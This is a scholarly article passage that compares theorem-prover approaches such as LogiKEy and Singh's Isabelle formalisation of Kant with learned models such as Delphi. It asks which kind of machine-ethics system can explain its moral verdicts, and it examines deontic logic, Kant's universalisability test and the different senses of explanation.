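# Logic or machine learning for computational ethics: which can explain its moral judgements?

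## What it means for a machine to explain a moral judgement

Researchers in computational ethics, also called machine ethics or automated ethics, build programs that make or support moral judgements. Such a program takes a description of an act, or of a choice between acts, and returns a verdict that the act is permitted, forbidden or required, or that one act is better than another. Some researchers write a moral theory in a formal language and have a program derive verdicts from it. Others train a program on people's moral judgements and let it generalise to new cases. The two methods differ in how many situations they can handle and in what they can offer someone who asks the reason for a verdict.

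The second difference is easier to see in an example. A borrower who needs money promises to repay a loan in order to get it, knowing that repayment will be impossible. Immanuel Kant used this example in 1785. Most people would call the promise wrong, so only the explanation is left to argue about.

### What the programs take in and return

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a 2021 talk, gives a compact definition of an ethical reasoner. It is a function

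ER: (L × EE × A) → P(A)

where L is a formal language for describing situations, EE is the set of possible "ethical encodings" (rules, or numbers that stand for how good or bad outcomes are), A is the set of actions, and P(A) is the set of all subsets of A. The program takes a situation, an encoding and the available actions, and returns the actions that it allows. One of Dennis's examples is an autonomous aircraft with three plans open to it. Turning left damages the aircraft and some airport hardware, turning right damages the aircraft and risks hitting people, and carrying on risks a collision with a manned aircraft. The encoding ranks ethical concerns by seriousness, and the aircraft turns left.

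This function outputs a set of actions but no reasons for them, so an explanation has to come from somewhere else.

*Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes other programs that take in and return quite different things. Jeremy, a program from 2005, applies a form of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure. Its user enters each possible action, the people it affects, and a rough estimate of how much pleasure or displeasure each of them will get and how likely that is. Jeremy returns the action with the greatest net pleasure. Given a desperate borrower and a lender too rich to miss the money, it could well recommend the false promise. Delphi, a language model from 2021 that learned from people's moral judgements, takes an everyday situation in ordinary English and returns a short verdict without reasons. Truth-Teller, from 1994, compares two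 dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and prints the reasons for and against telling it in each, but returns no verdict.

Researchers usually sort these systems by where their moral standards come from. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, describe the designer's problem as deciding what role ethical theory should play in the system's control architecture. In a top-down system, people write in a moral theory or a set of rules and the program derives its verdicts from them. A bottom-up system learns to give verdicts from examples, feedback or experience. Hybrid systems do some of each. The categories are not sharply separated. Dennis, for example, asks how to classify a system that learned its own way of earning a reward its designers wrote by hand.

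Zhong and colleagues list 32 works on top-down methods, 12 on bottom-up methods and 8 on hybrids, with one work appearing twice. Of the 32 top-down works, 25 use logic. The survey is not meant to be exhaustive, and it barely covers general-purpose language models, which anyone can ask about any dilemma, so its numbers better reflect what researchers in this field have written than what people use. The choice of method tends to follow the choice of moral source. About 70% of the papers that start from rules or consequences use top-down methods, and about 80% of those that start from datasets or examples use bottom-up ones.

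The survey also reports that nearly half of the top-down papers contain no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up papers include one. It sorts the evaluations by fit with a moral theory, fit with human judgement, and use of computing resources, but not by the quality of a program's explanations, even though Zhong and colleagues credit logic-based methods with explainability and call learned methods opaque. That contrast is common in the field, and it seems to rest mostly on how the systems work inside rather than on tests of what people learned from them.

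Some researchers now doubt that either logic or machine learning is enough on its own. In *Between Rules and Reasoning*, an invited talk at a January 2026 workshop on machine ethics, Tennant places the methods on a continuum from learned ethics to rigid formal logic and argues that neither extreme has succeeded alone.

### Deciding what to do and being right

All these programs, except those that only list reasons, carry out an ethical decision procedure, a method that takes a description of an act and returns a moral verdict meant to guide action. A decision procedure differs from a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right or wrong. Bales (1971) gave the classic statement of this difference in *Act-utilitarianism*, separating accounts of "right-making characteristics" from decision-making procedures.

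Bales's article, which also appeared in Polish as *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), answers several related objections to act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. One objection is that weighing consequences takes time, so a person who stops to compare rescuing a drowning man with not rescuing him has in effect chosen not to rescue him. A stronger version is that calculating is itself an act, so the utilitarian must first calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Utilitarians usually reply that people can follow rules of thumb such as "keep your promises", which save time and mostly lead to good results, although the rule never settles whether keeping a particular promise was right. Critics answer that someone still has to decide when to trust the rule, which restarts the regress. Bales argues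 that the objections fail because they treat the theory as a method for making decisions, when it is an account of what makes acts right. Later utilitarians built this distinction into their theories, and Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls the result indirect utilitarianism.

The distinction matters for explanation because a program's procedure may not take into account what makes the act wrong. Suppose a program checks the loan against a list of rules of thumb, finds "keep your promises" and returns "forbidden". If act utilitarianism is true, the promise is wrong because of its effects on the lender and other people. The program never evaluated those effects, so even a complete record of its steps would leave out the reason the promise is wrong.

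Limits on computing time push designers towards shortcuts of this sort. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the problem with a salad bar. With 30 ingredients whose flavours interact, finding the best salad by brute force means considering 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one a second. The number of possible plans of action grows in the same way. Designers can often settle for an approximate method, which guarantees an answer within a fixed distance of the best one. The steps of such a method show why the search stopped where it did, but not that the chosen act is the best. Stenseke adds that moral theories do not fully separate what is good from how to pursue it, since a theory of what is good also gives some guidance on how to act.

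### Two answers to the borrower

A top-down program could judge the loan by Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which allows a person to act only on a maxim that everyone could act on without contradiction. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, here in the form of circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a system of this type in Isabelle/HOL, a program that finds and checks proofs. Much simplified, the output for the loan might look like this:

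1. An act is forbidden if its maxim would defeat its own goal were everyone to act on it.
2. The borrower's maxim is: when short of money and unable to repay, promise to repay, in order to get a loan.
3. If everyone in that position made such promises, no lender would believe them.
4. A promise that no lender believes gets nobody a loan.
5. So the maxim would defeat its own goal, and the promise is forbidden.

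The borrower can dispute individual lines of the derivation. Line 3 is a claim about lenders, and some of them might go on lending against security. Line 2 depends on how the case was described, and the borrower may have seen a one-in-three chance of being able to repay. If the description is corrected, the program can run again and return a new derivation. Line 1 is harder to settle, because the borrower may want to know why this test should decide the matter, and the derivation only assumes that it should.

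Being able to find the faulty line is useful even when the verdict is absurd. In another of Dennis's examples, a smart home has to decide whether to evacuate people during a fire. The encoding gives −1 to people leaving the house and +10 to people being safe, and the program applies the principle of double effect, which requires a positive balance of consequences and forbids intended bad ones. The balance is positive, but leaving is the means to safety, so it counts as an intended bad consequence and the house does not evacuate. Anyone who reads the encoding can find the −1 that led to this verdict.

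A learned model would return something shorter for the loan, perhaps "It's wrong" with a confidence of 0.97. If it is a language model, the borrower can ask why and will get a fluent reply, for instance that the lender is relying on a promise the borrower knows to be empty. That is a decent reason, but it may have had nothing to do with the verdict. The model might have answered differently if the lender had been a bank, or if the description had used "said" in place of "promised". People who tried out Delphi found that they could influence its output by rewording the input, according to Zhong and colleagues. The stated reason can't settle whether it affected the verdict, but the borrower can find out by running the model on altered descriptions and looking at the pattern of new verdicts.

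### Four things that go by the name of explanation

The borrower is asking for different things, all called "explanation", and each can occur without the others. A *trace* is a record of the steps the computation went through. A *justification* is a set of premises from which the verdict follows and which a person could accept as reasons. A *faithful account* is a statement of what actually produced the verdict. Sometimes people want *understanding*, which is a state of the person who receives the explanation, not a property of the program or its output.

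A neural network's trace is a list of millions or billions of multiplications and additions. Engineers can store the complete list for the loan verdict, but it contains no moral premise, does not identify which feature of the loan made the difference, and does not help anyone who reads it understand the verdict. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes providing information from giving an explanation or justification, which it limits to cases where people can probe and challenge the logic behind a decision.

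A verdict can come with a justification and no other kind of explanation. Suppose a model returns "forbidden" whenever a description contains the word "false", and its designer attaches the same paragraph of Kant to every such verdict. The paragraph is a respectable argument against false promises, but it played no part in the computation and doesn't record any of the steps, and a borrower who has never read Kant may not understand it.

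Suppose a researcher runs this model on a few thousand pairs of descriptions and finds that the word "false" decides every verdict. This is a faithful account of the model's verdicts, and the researcher didn't need a record of its internal steps to reach it. But it doesn't justify the verdicts, because the presence of a word in a description doesn't make an act wrong. It may not help the borrower understand the verdict either, if it is presented as a table of regression coefficients.

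An explanation can also produce understanding without stating any premises or having any connection to a computation. The remark "imagine that your sister had lent her savings on a promise like that" might help the borrower see what is wrong with the act. The borrower would then understand the wrong but not the program, and another explanation could do the reverse.

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) define machine explainability by whether people can comprehend the system's reasons, and they note that different groups of people will need different explanations. They argue that even a system that behaved as well as is logically possible would not earn justified trust if nobody could understand why it acted. Their example is a hospital robot that could resuscitate a patient now but would then run out of power and be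 unable to resuscitate others later. Leaving to recharge might have the higher expected value, but people who saw the robot leave would stop trusting it.

The main attraction of logic is that the same five lines of the loan derivation can serve as a summary trace, a justification and a faithful account. Whether they also bring understanding depends on the reader.

### Explaining afterwards, or building models people can read

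Designers of learned models can offer more than a verdict in two broad ways. They can provide a post-hoc explanation, which comes after the verdict, either from a separate method or from the model's own account of itself. Or they can build an inherently interpretable model, whose working parts people can read directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew nearly the same distinction, between transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the same division as one between how a model functions and how it behaved.

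The best-known argument for choosing interpretable models is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Developers often explain a black box model by training a second, simpler model to imitate it. Rudin reasons that if the imitation were perfect, one could use it and discard the original. So any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. This inference is slightly hasty, because a summary can leave things out without stating anything false. But Rudin also criticises explanations for what they omit. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model relied on, can look nearly identical whether they are given as evidence that the picture shows a husky or that it shows a flute.

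Rudin also argues that an imitation can match the original model's outputs and still misrepresent how the original produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history, so the linear model could predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them. In the loan case, an imitation might indicate that the model's judgements depend on broken promises when they actually depend on mentions of debt, because the two nearly always appeared together in the model's training examples.

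The interpretable models that Rudin recommends often lose little accuracy. A learned model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin concludes from results like this that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Moral cases may or may not come as structured data. If someone has already coded the loan as "intends not to repay: yes; lender relies on the promise: yes; under threat: no", a short list of learned rules may be enough, but a paragraph of English about the loan has no such coding.

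Researchers also disagree about what counts as readable. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 reply to the case for interpretable models, objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that even models such as decision trees need explaining. The same objection applies to a top-down program with several hundred rules.

### The question in dispute

Supporters of top-down systems hold that people can inspect how a program reaches its verdicts if it derives them from stated principles. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives this scrutability and predictable behaviour as reasons to build such systems. Supporters of learned and mixed systems can reply that an explanation is of little use if the program cannot judge the case at hand, and that learned models may be able to give reasons too. Both positions assume that people affected by a moral judgement are owed reasons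 for it, an idea with roots in law and philosophy. The question is whether this demand for explanation favours logic over machine learning and, if it does, whether it is a demand for a trace, a justification, a faithful account or understanding.

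## The case for logic: moral verdicts as checked proofs

Supporters of top-down systems often call them explainable and leave it at that. A fuller argument comes from Singh's Kantian system and from Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, who present LogiKEy, a framework for building ethical and legal reasoners inside theorem provers. Singh built on logical tools from the same project, and the two works give much the same reasons for using logic. Set out in premises, the argument they share is roughly this:

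1. Computers now take part in decisions where a moral mistake can do serious harm, for instance in medicine, policing and driving.
2. People need to be able to challenge the moral verdicts behind such decisions, so that mistakes come to light and trust has some basis.
3. To challenge a verdict, a person needs to see the premises it rests on and the steps that lead from them to it.
4. A theorem prover working from a written moral theory supplies the premises and checks the steps.
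5. A model that learned to judge from examples, with no explicit theory, supplies neither.
6. So high-stakes verdicts should come from a written theory and a theorem prover, or should at least have to pass a check by one.

The conclusion has an "or" because the two works have different aims. Singh's program makes the moral judgements itself. In LogiKEy's design, an AI planner, which can be a neural network, proposes actions, and a separate ethical reasoner checks each proposal against a written theory before the machine carries it out. Benzmüller and colleagues care more about whether a critical action passes this check than about how the planner arrived at it. This version of the case for logic lets learned systems propose actions but not make the final decision. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, add that learned systems would benefit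 from an explicit language, because people could then scrutinise what these had learned and transfer it to other systems.

Singh's main evidence for premise 5 is Delphi, early versions of which endorsed genocide if it made everyone happy. With no theory behind the answer, nobody could determine why Delphi gave it. But the same episode suggests that premise 3 is too strong. People knew at once that the verdict was wrong and needed no premises to reject it, though they could not find the mistake or work out which other verdicts shared it. *Automated Kantian Ethics* goes further and claims that nobody can argue analytically for or against the conclusions of such systems, which seems true of a system's reasons but not of its conclusions. The argument is more convincing if "challenge" means finding and repairing an error.

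Premise 4 depends on what a theorem prover does, and on how much of a moral theory survives translation into its language.

### How Isabelle checks a proof

Isabelle/HOL works from definitions, axioms and a statement to prove, all written by a person. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which statements can generalise over properties and sets as well as individuals. Every expression has a type, such as a truth value, an individual, or a function from individuals to truth values, and the types prevent the self-referential paradoxes that arose in early set theory.

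A small part of the program, called the kernel, does the checking. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces this design to Robin Milner's earlier prover, Edinburgh LCF. In the programming language underneath Isabelle, "theorem" is a type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. Each function carries out a basic rule of inference, such as the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Procedures outside the kernel can search for proofs by any method. If one of them has a bug, it may fail to find a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem unless the kernel is faulty or the user's axioms imply it.

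Paulson and colleagues mention that this design also means the program doesn't need to store its proofs. The guarantee comes from the way the theorem was made. So people usually read a proof script, which Isabelle follows to construct the kernel's inferences and which is much shorter than a full trace of them.

A tool called Sledgehammer does much of the searching. When the user asks for help, it selects hundreds of possibly relevant facts from the library and the user's own file, translates them along with the goal, and sends them to several outside provers. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer passes the facts used in its proof to Metis, a weaker prover inside Isabelle, which builds a new proof through the kernel. In *Sledgehammer*, Paulson (2022) recalls that the outside prover served only to show that a proof existed and which facts it used. The translations are unsound, so an outside prover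 may "prove" something false. Paulson writes that Sledgehammer's output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted". The Isabelle manual calls the rebuilt proofs correct by construction.

For a moral verdict, the list of facts is at least as useful as the guarantee. An author might state a dozen assumptions about lenders, promises and money, and the script will list the four that the proof needed. Anyone who disputes the verdict then knows which assumptions to challenge.

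Isabelle sometimes fails to reconstruct a proof that an outside prover has found. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, found that this happened with certain theorems about their logic because Isabelle's internal provers were too weak. The paper marks these theorems with "sorry", a command that makes Isabelle accept a statement without a proof. Anyone who relies on them has to trust the outside provers, but the command shows which theorems are affected.

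A second tool, Nitpick, looks for countermodels. A countermodel is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose someone writing the loan derivation forgets to state that a promise nobody believes gets nobody a loan. When used to check whether the borrower's plan must fail, Nitpick could return a small situation in which no lender believes the promise and the borrower gets the money anyway, revealing the missing premise. Nitpick can also show that the axioms are consistent by finding a situation in which all of them are true. Failing to find a countermodel doesn't prove that the conclusion follows. Nitpick only explores finite situations, and Benzmüller and colleagues mention that it gave no useful response for a student's encoding of a logic of action over time that needs infinite ones.

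### Writing "ought" in a logic that lacks it

Higher-order logic has no symbol for obligation. Logicians have designed many deontic logics, which have operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Few of these have their own theorem provers, and writing one is slow, expert work. LogiKEy avoids this work by defining the deontic logic inside higher-order logic, a technique Benzmüller calls a shallow semantical embedding.

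The main idea is to treat a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The borrower repays" becomes the set of worlds where the borrower repays. In Isabelle such a set is a function that takes a world and returns true or false, and the ordinary connectives become operations on these functions:

- not A: λw. ¬A(w), the worlds where A is false
- A or B: λw. A(w) ∨ B(w), the worlds where at least one of them is true
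- necessarily A: λw. ∀v. A(v), which holds if A is true in every world
- A is valid: ∀w. A(w)

Here λw means "the function that takes a world w and returns what follows".

Obligation needs something more. In system E, a logic due to Lennart Åqvist, the extra ingredient is a relation that ranks worlds as better or worse. Singh writes O{A|B} for "A is obligatory in the context B". System E makes this true when the best worlds in which B holds are all worlds in which A holds:

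O{A|B} is true if and only if opt(B) ⊆ A,

where opt(B) contains each B-world that is at least as good as every other B-world. The whole embedding takes about 30 lines of Isabelle code. Users can then type obligations in the notation of the deontic logic, while Sledgehammer and Nitpick work on the definitions underneath.

Benzmüller and colleagues organise the work in three layers, with a logic at the bottom, a moral or legal theory written in that logic above it, and applications at the top. If an application gives a bad result, the fault may lie in any layer. The logic is a short file that the theory imports, so the theory's author can replace it and run everything again. This matters because specialists have not agreed on the best deontic logic, and Benzmüller and colleagues expect the disagreement to last.

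The embedding could itself misrepresent the logic, so its designers try to prove that it is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the deontic logic if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues proved this by hand in a 2018 paper for the logic that Singh uses. LogiKEy's developers concede that a proof on paper can't rule out bugs in the code, so they recommend testing the code as well. Higher-order logic is also undecidable, which means that no program can settle every question in it. This has often not been a problem in LogiKEy case studies, though a search can still end without an answer.

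### Why an obligation needs a context

The simplest deontic logic, standard deontic logic, has an operator O with no place for a context. Two of its principles are that O(p → q) and O p together imply O q, and that O p and O ¬p are never both true. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic goes wrong on four ordinary sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
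2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences appear to be consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The natural translations are O g, O(g → t), ¬g → O ¬t, and ¬g. Sentences 1 and 2 then imply O t, and sentences 3 and 4 imply O ¬t, which is a contradiction. Other translations avoid the contradiction, but they make one sentence follow from another. If sentence 2 becomes g → O t, it follows trivially from sentence 4 and no longer expresses a separate duty. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1.

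The trouble comes from sentence 3, a contrary-to-duty obligation, which states what Jones should do once he has failed in a duty. A machine that acts among people will need many such rules. A dyadic deontic logic can express them because it gives every obligation a context. Sentence 1 becomes O{g|⊤}, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, and sentences 2 and 3 become O{t|g} and O{¬t|¬g}. A ranking of four worlds from best to worst shows that the three are consistent in system E: Jones goes and tells, goes without telling, stays at home and says nothing, and stays at home after saying he would come. Jones goes in the best world overall, tells in the best world where he goes, and says nothing in the best world where he stays at home. All three obligations therefore hold, even if Jones stays at home.

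Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, ran a case with the same structure in Isabelle, using norms from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. A separate agreement requires it to keep lawfully processed data. In this case, the company has processed some data unlawfully. As a test, they also added an unrelated sentence about killing the boss.

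With standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no situation in which all of this was true, and four outside provers derived a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the provers also proved that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase them, and that someone ought to kill the boss. When the imported logic was changed to a dyadic one and the norms were left as they were, Nitpick found a consistent situation, the provers derived the duty to erase, and neither of the other conclusions followed.

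The proof that someone ought to kill the boss went wrong because of the logic it used, not because of a mistake in reasoning. A reader might not think of that logic as a premise. If premise 3 of the argument for logic is right, people who want to challenge a verdict also need to see which logic was chosen, and LogiKEy puts that choice in a file they can read.

The dyadic logic in that experiment, which is also the one Singh uses, comes from José Carmo and Andrew Jones. It does not rank worlds. It has a function, ob, that assigns to each context the set of things that are obligatory in it, subject to five conditions:

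- The impossible is never obligatory.
- Only what a sentence says about worlds inside the context matters.
- If several things are obligatory in a context and can all be true there together, their combination is obligatory too.
- If A is obligatory in a context, then "either the context does not obtain or A" is obligatory in any wider context.
- An obligation carries over to any narrower context in which it is still possible to meet it.

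The last condition is what resolves Jones's case. Once Jones has stayed at home, the duty to go no longer carries over, because he can't meet it there. But the conditions do not remove every conflict. Since Jones ought to tell if he goes, widening the context gives a general duty either to stay at home or to tell. If we then narrow the context to the worlds where he does not tell, he can meet that duty only by staying at home, but the general duty to go carries over as well. So, given that Jones does not tell, he ought to go and he ought to stay at home. No formal contradiction follows, because the logic combines obligations only when it is possible to meet them together, but the result is not sensible advice. Benzmüller and colleagues note that the logician Kjos-Hanssen has pointed out a limitation of this logic, and they treat the logic as one option among several.

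### Kant's test in symbols

Neither system E nor the Carmo and Jones logic includes a moral theory. They define the rules for how obligations combine, but not what anyone is obliged to do. Singh adds the moral theory as a single axiom, a version of Kant's Formula of Universal Law, in about 100 lines of code on top of the existing logic.

Singh argues that Kant's theory is the easiest to automate, not that it is the best. A consequentialist program needs to know the state of the world before and after an act, and the work grows with the number of people affected. A program based on virtue would have to represent a person's character. Kant's test depends only on the form of a principle, so the number of people an act affects doesn't change how much the program has to represent.

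The axiom rests on a short chain of definitions:

- A maxim is a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do A for goal G". C and G are sentences. A is an open sentence, such as "falsely promises to repay", which becomes a sentence when applied to a person.
- Person s wills the maxim if, at every world, C → A(s). Whenever the circumstances hold, s performs the act.
- The maxim is effective for s if s wills it ⟺ G. The goal comes about exactly when s acts on the maxim.
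- The maxim is not universalisable if, whenever everyone wills it, it is not effective for s.
- The Formula of Universal Law says that, for every maxim and every person, if the maxim is well-formed and not universalisable, it is prohibited for that person.

A maxim is meant to count as well-formed if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" is badly formed.

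In a world where everyone wills the maxim, s wills it too, so the test only has to check whether the goal then fails, as it does for the borrower's false promise.

This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a maxim is wrong if universal adoption would make it self-defeating. An older reading forbids only maxims that would become impossible to act on if everyone adopted them. It rules out false promises, because the practice of promising would disappear, but it can't rule out acts that don't depend on a practice. Korsgaard's example is a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Killing would remain possible even if everyone did it. The maxim still fails on Korsgaard's reading, because universal adoption would undermine the security of the mother's own life, which she needs to sleep. Her own mother could have killed her when she was a crying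 infant.

Before adding the axiom, Singh ran Nitpick, which found a countermodel to it with one person and one world. In that world, the circumstances hold, the person does not act and the goal does not come about, so the deontic logic does not already imply the axiom. After adding the axiom, Singh ran Nitpick again and it found a model with one world and two people, which shows that the enlarged theory is consistent.

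### Lies, jokes and a murderer

The main demonstration in *Automated Kantian Ethics* is a proof that lying is prohibited. It states five assumptions:

1. The maxim m consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
2. m is well-formed, for every person and at every world.
3. m is a lie. Its act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood, and its goal requires that someone believe the falsehood.
4. If everyone utters a given statement as a falsehood, nobody believes that statement.
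5. The circumstances of m hold at every world under consideration.

Singh calls the fourth assumption the convention of trust, and it is the only one about how people behave. The intended argument starts by supposing that everyone wills m. Since the circumstances hold, everyone then utters the falsehood. By the convention of trust, nobody believes it. But the goal required that someone believe it, so the goal fails. The maxim is therefore not universalisable, and the Formula of Universal Law prohibits it.

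A critic could object to the definition of a lie, which leaves out the liar's intention, as Singh acknowledges. The convention of trust might also fail for some statements. For example, people who all deny having cheated at cards may still believe one another.

The proof that Isabelle checked, however, does not use this argument. The published script has three steps, and none of them cites the convention of trust or the assumption that m is a lie. They cite the maxim's form, its well-formedness, the assumption that the circumstances hold and the Formula of Universal Law. The reason appears to be the way Singh wrote well-formedness in symbols. The formula requires that, at every world,

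¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)).

In classical logic, "not (if C then G)" is true only where C is true and G is false. Read literally, a well-formed maxim is therefore one whose circumstances hold at every world, whose goal never comes about, and whose act s never performs. The second assumption applies this to everyone, so nobody acts on m at any world. "Whenever everyone wills m, it is not effective" is then true because there are no cases in which everyone wills m, and the axiom prohibits m whatever m is about. Saying that the circumstances do not contain the goal means only that C does not always bring G with it, so the negation would have to go in front of "at every world".

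An old complaint about Kant is that his ban on lying seems to cover jokes, even though nobody is meant to believe them. Korsgaard answers that the purpose of a joke is to amuse, which does not depend on deception. Singh defines a joke as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal does not require anyone to believe it. If everyone joked, nobody would believe the jokes but they could still be funny, so the maxim passes the test. Isabelle accepts a proof that joking is permissible. The proof cites the maxim's form, its well-formedness and the definition of a joke, but not the Formula of Universal Law. Taken literally, that axiom would prohibit this maxim as well, so the proof's assumptions may contradict one another.

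In the third case, Kant's most notorious, a murderer named Bill comes to the door and asks for Sara, who is hiding inside. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers and search the house, so Kant's test seems to forbid the lie that would save Sara. Korsgaard replies that Bill can't reveal his purpose and has to assume that the person at the door doesn't know who he is. He is therefore deceiving that person, and the maxim is one of lying to a liar. The lie would still work if everyone adopted this maxim, because Bill doesn't realise that it applies to him. Korsgaard accepts that the reply fails for a murderer who states his purpose, and thinks the right response then is to refuse to answer.

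Singh lists three common-sense assumptions behind this reply: Bill will not search the house if he believes Sara is out, people do not believe a statement they think is a lie, and if everyone adopts a maxim, everyone believes that everyone else has adopted it. Singh calls the third the heaviest. The system then proves that lying to the murderer is permissible. According to a comment in the code, the assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof doesn't use them, so Isabelle proved Korsgaard's conclusion without using her reasons.

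These examples weaken the claim that the system performs "sophisticated moral reasoning", at least in the published form. They weaken the argument from inspectability less, because anyone who compares the list of assumptions with the list of facts cited can see that the English argument doesn't match the formal proof, and the mismatch appears to come from a single line of code.

### Eight tests

Singh also asks whether the system is faithful to Kant, and tries to make the question precise with eight tests. Most are sentences in the logic that express something a Kantian would expect, and the system passes each of these if Isabelle can prove the sentence. Singh ran the same tests on the raw deontic logic and on a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976, which nobody had implemented before. In Kroy's version, roughly, if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone.

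The first test is whether the formula adds anything to the deontic logic. The second is whether a maxim that is obligatory for one person is obligatory for all. The third requires that obligations never contradict each other, and the fourth that a duty to do A and a duty to do B amount to a duty to do both. The remaining four require the system to prohibit acts that could not be universal, to represent maxims as well as acts, to prohibit wrongs that depend on a convention, such as false promising, and to prohibit wrongs that don't, such as murder. The raw logic passes none of the eight tests, Kroy's version passes only the first two, and Singh's version passes all of them.

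This result is weaker than the score makes it look. Singh checked the formalisation against the tests while developing it, as programmers often do, so a full score was the condition for stopping. Singh also set the tests, and some of them restate choices already made, such as taking maxims as the input. The raw logic could not have passed the first test, which requires a system to be stronger than the raw logic. The third and fourth tests also overlap. Singh proves that if duties combine, there can't be both a duty to do A and a duty not to do A, because together they would make a duty to do the impossible, which the logic rules out. Three of the tests check whether the system can prohibit something, and an axiom that prohibits every well-formed maxim would probably do well on those even if it didn't capture Kant's reasons.

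Whether a system is faithful to Kant is usually a matter of impression, but the tests are still useful because a critic can point to a particular sentence and say that Kant would not have accepted it, or propose a ninth test. Jokes would be a good source of further tests, since a system also has to avoid condemning innocent acts.

While formalizing the theory, Singh found that it becomes inconsistent if the Formula of Universal Law covers badly formed maxims, and so restricted the axiom to well-formed ones. The literature on Kant does not discuss this condition. Singh explains it philosophically, saying that "I will do X when X for reason X" can't guide anyone's action and so is the wrong kind of thing for a moral test to evaluate. On this view, automated ethics can teach philosophers something about their own theories.

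The inconsistency is in the formal theory, and Isabelle's tools are good at establishing facts about such theories. Whether Kant's ethics shares the inconsistency depends on the translation. The restriction that restored consistency excludes much more than the breakfast maxim. Read literally, its condition fails for any person who performs the act at even one world, so the axiom does not apply to a borrower who does make a false promise. A different definition of well-formedness might bring back the contradiction or show that it came from elsewhere in the definitions.

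### When the axioms are wrong

One objection is that a theorem prover guarantees only that the verdict follows from the axioms. If an axiom is bad, the prover can return a bad verdict with a valid proof, as the case of the boss shows. Certifying the proof as correct might even make the verdict more dangerous, because people may assume the premises were checked too.

Defenders of logic accept the first part of this, but they reply that the error is then in a written line, where a critic can find it and propose a replacement. LogiKEy includes this kind of correction in its method. After writing down a theory, users are supposed to explore its consequences and, if any are unexpected, revise the theory or the logic beneath it.

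The method has produced results outside ethics. Kurt Gödel left a formal argument for the existence of God, and when Benzmüller and others gave it to theorem provers, one of them, LEO-II, found that its axioms were inconsistent. Philosophers had studied the argument for years without noticing this. A variant by Dana Scott turned out to be consistent, and the provers verified all its steps. They also confirmed that Gödel's theory implies that there are no contingent truths, so everything that happens had to happen. This was unwelcome to most people who wanted to prove the existence of God, and it led to further revisions of the axioms.

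The largest example in ethics is Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, according to which every agent who acts for purposes has a claim right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth tried to derive it from the thought "I act voluntarily for some purpose". Whatever my purpose is, I value it. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods. Gewirth then argues that I have a right to them, and that every other agent has the same right. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded it in Isabelle, repaired some minor gaps that the provers exposed, and produced a checked proof whose steps correspond to Gewirth's own.

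Critics can no longer call this version of Gewirth's argument invalid. They can still dispute its conclusion, but only by rejecting one of the listed axioms or definitions. Many readers will look first at the step from "my freedom is a necessary good for me" to "others ought not to interfere with it". In the Isabelle version, that step takes a few lines, and each line lists the axioms it relies on. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller recommend explicit ethical theories for machines that must justify their decisions, with this kind of scrutiny in mind.

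The reply to the objection is sound, but it shows only that critics can find a fault, not that they will. They must be able to read the axioms and think to check them. Singh's definition of well-formedness was published in a paper about explainable judgements, beside an English explanation that it does not match. But a reader who notices the mismatch can move the negation, rerun the proof in Isabelle, and see whether proving that lying is wrong now requires the convention of trust.

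## The case for learning moral judgement from examples

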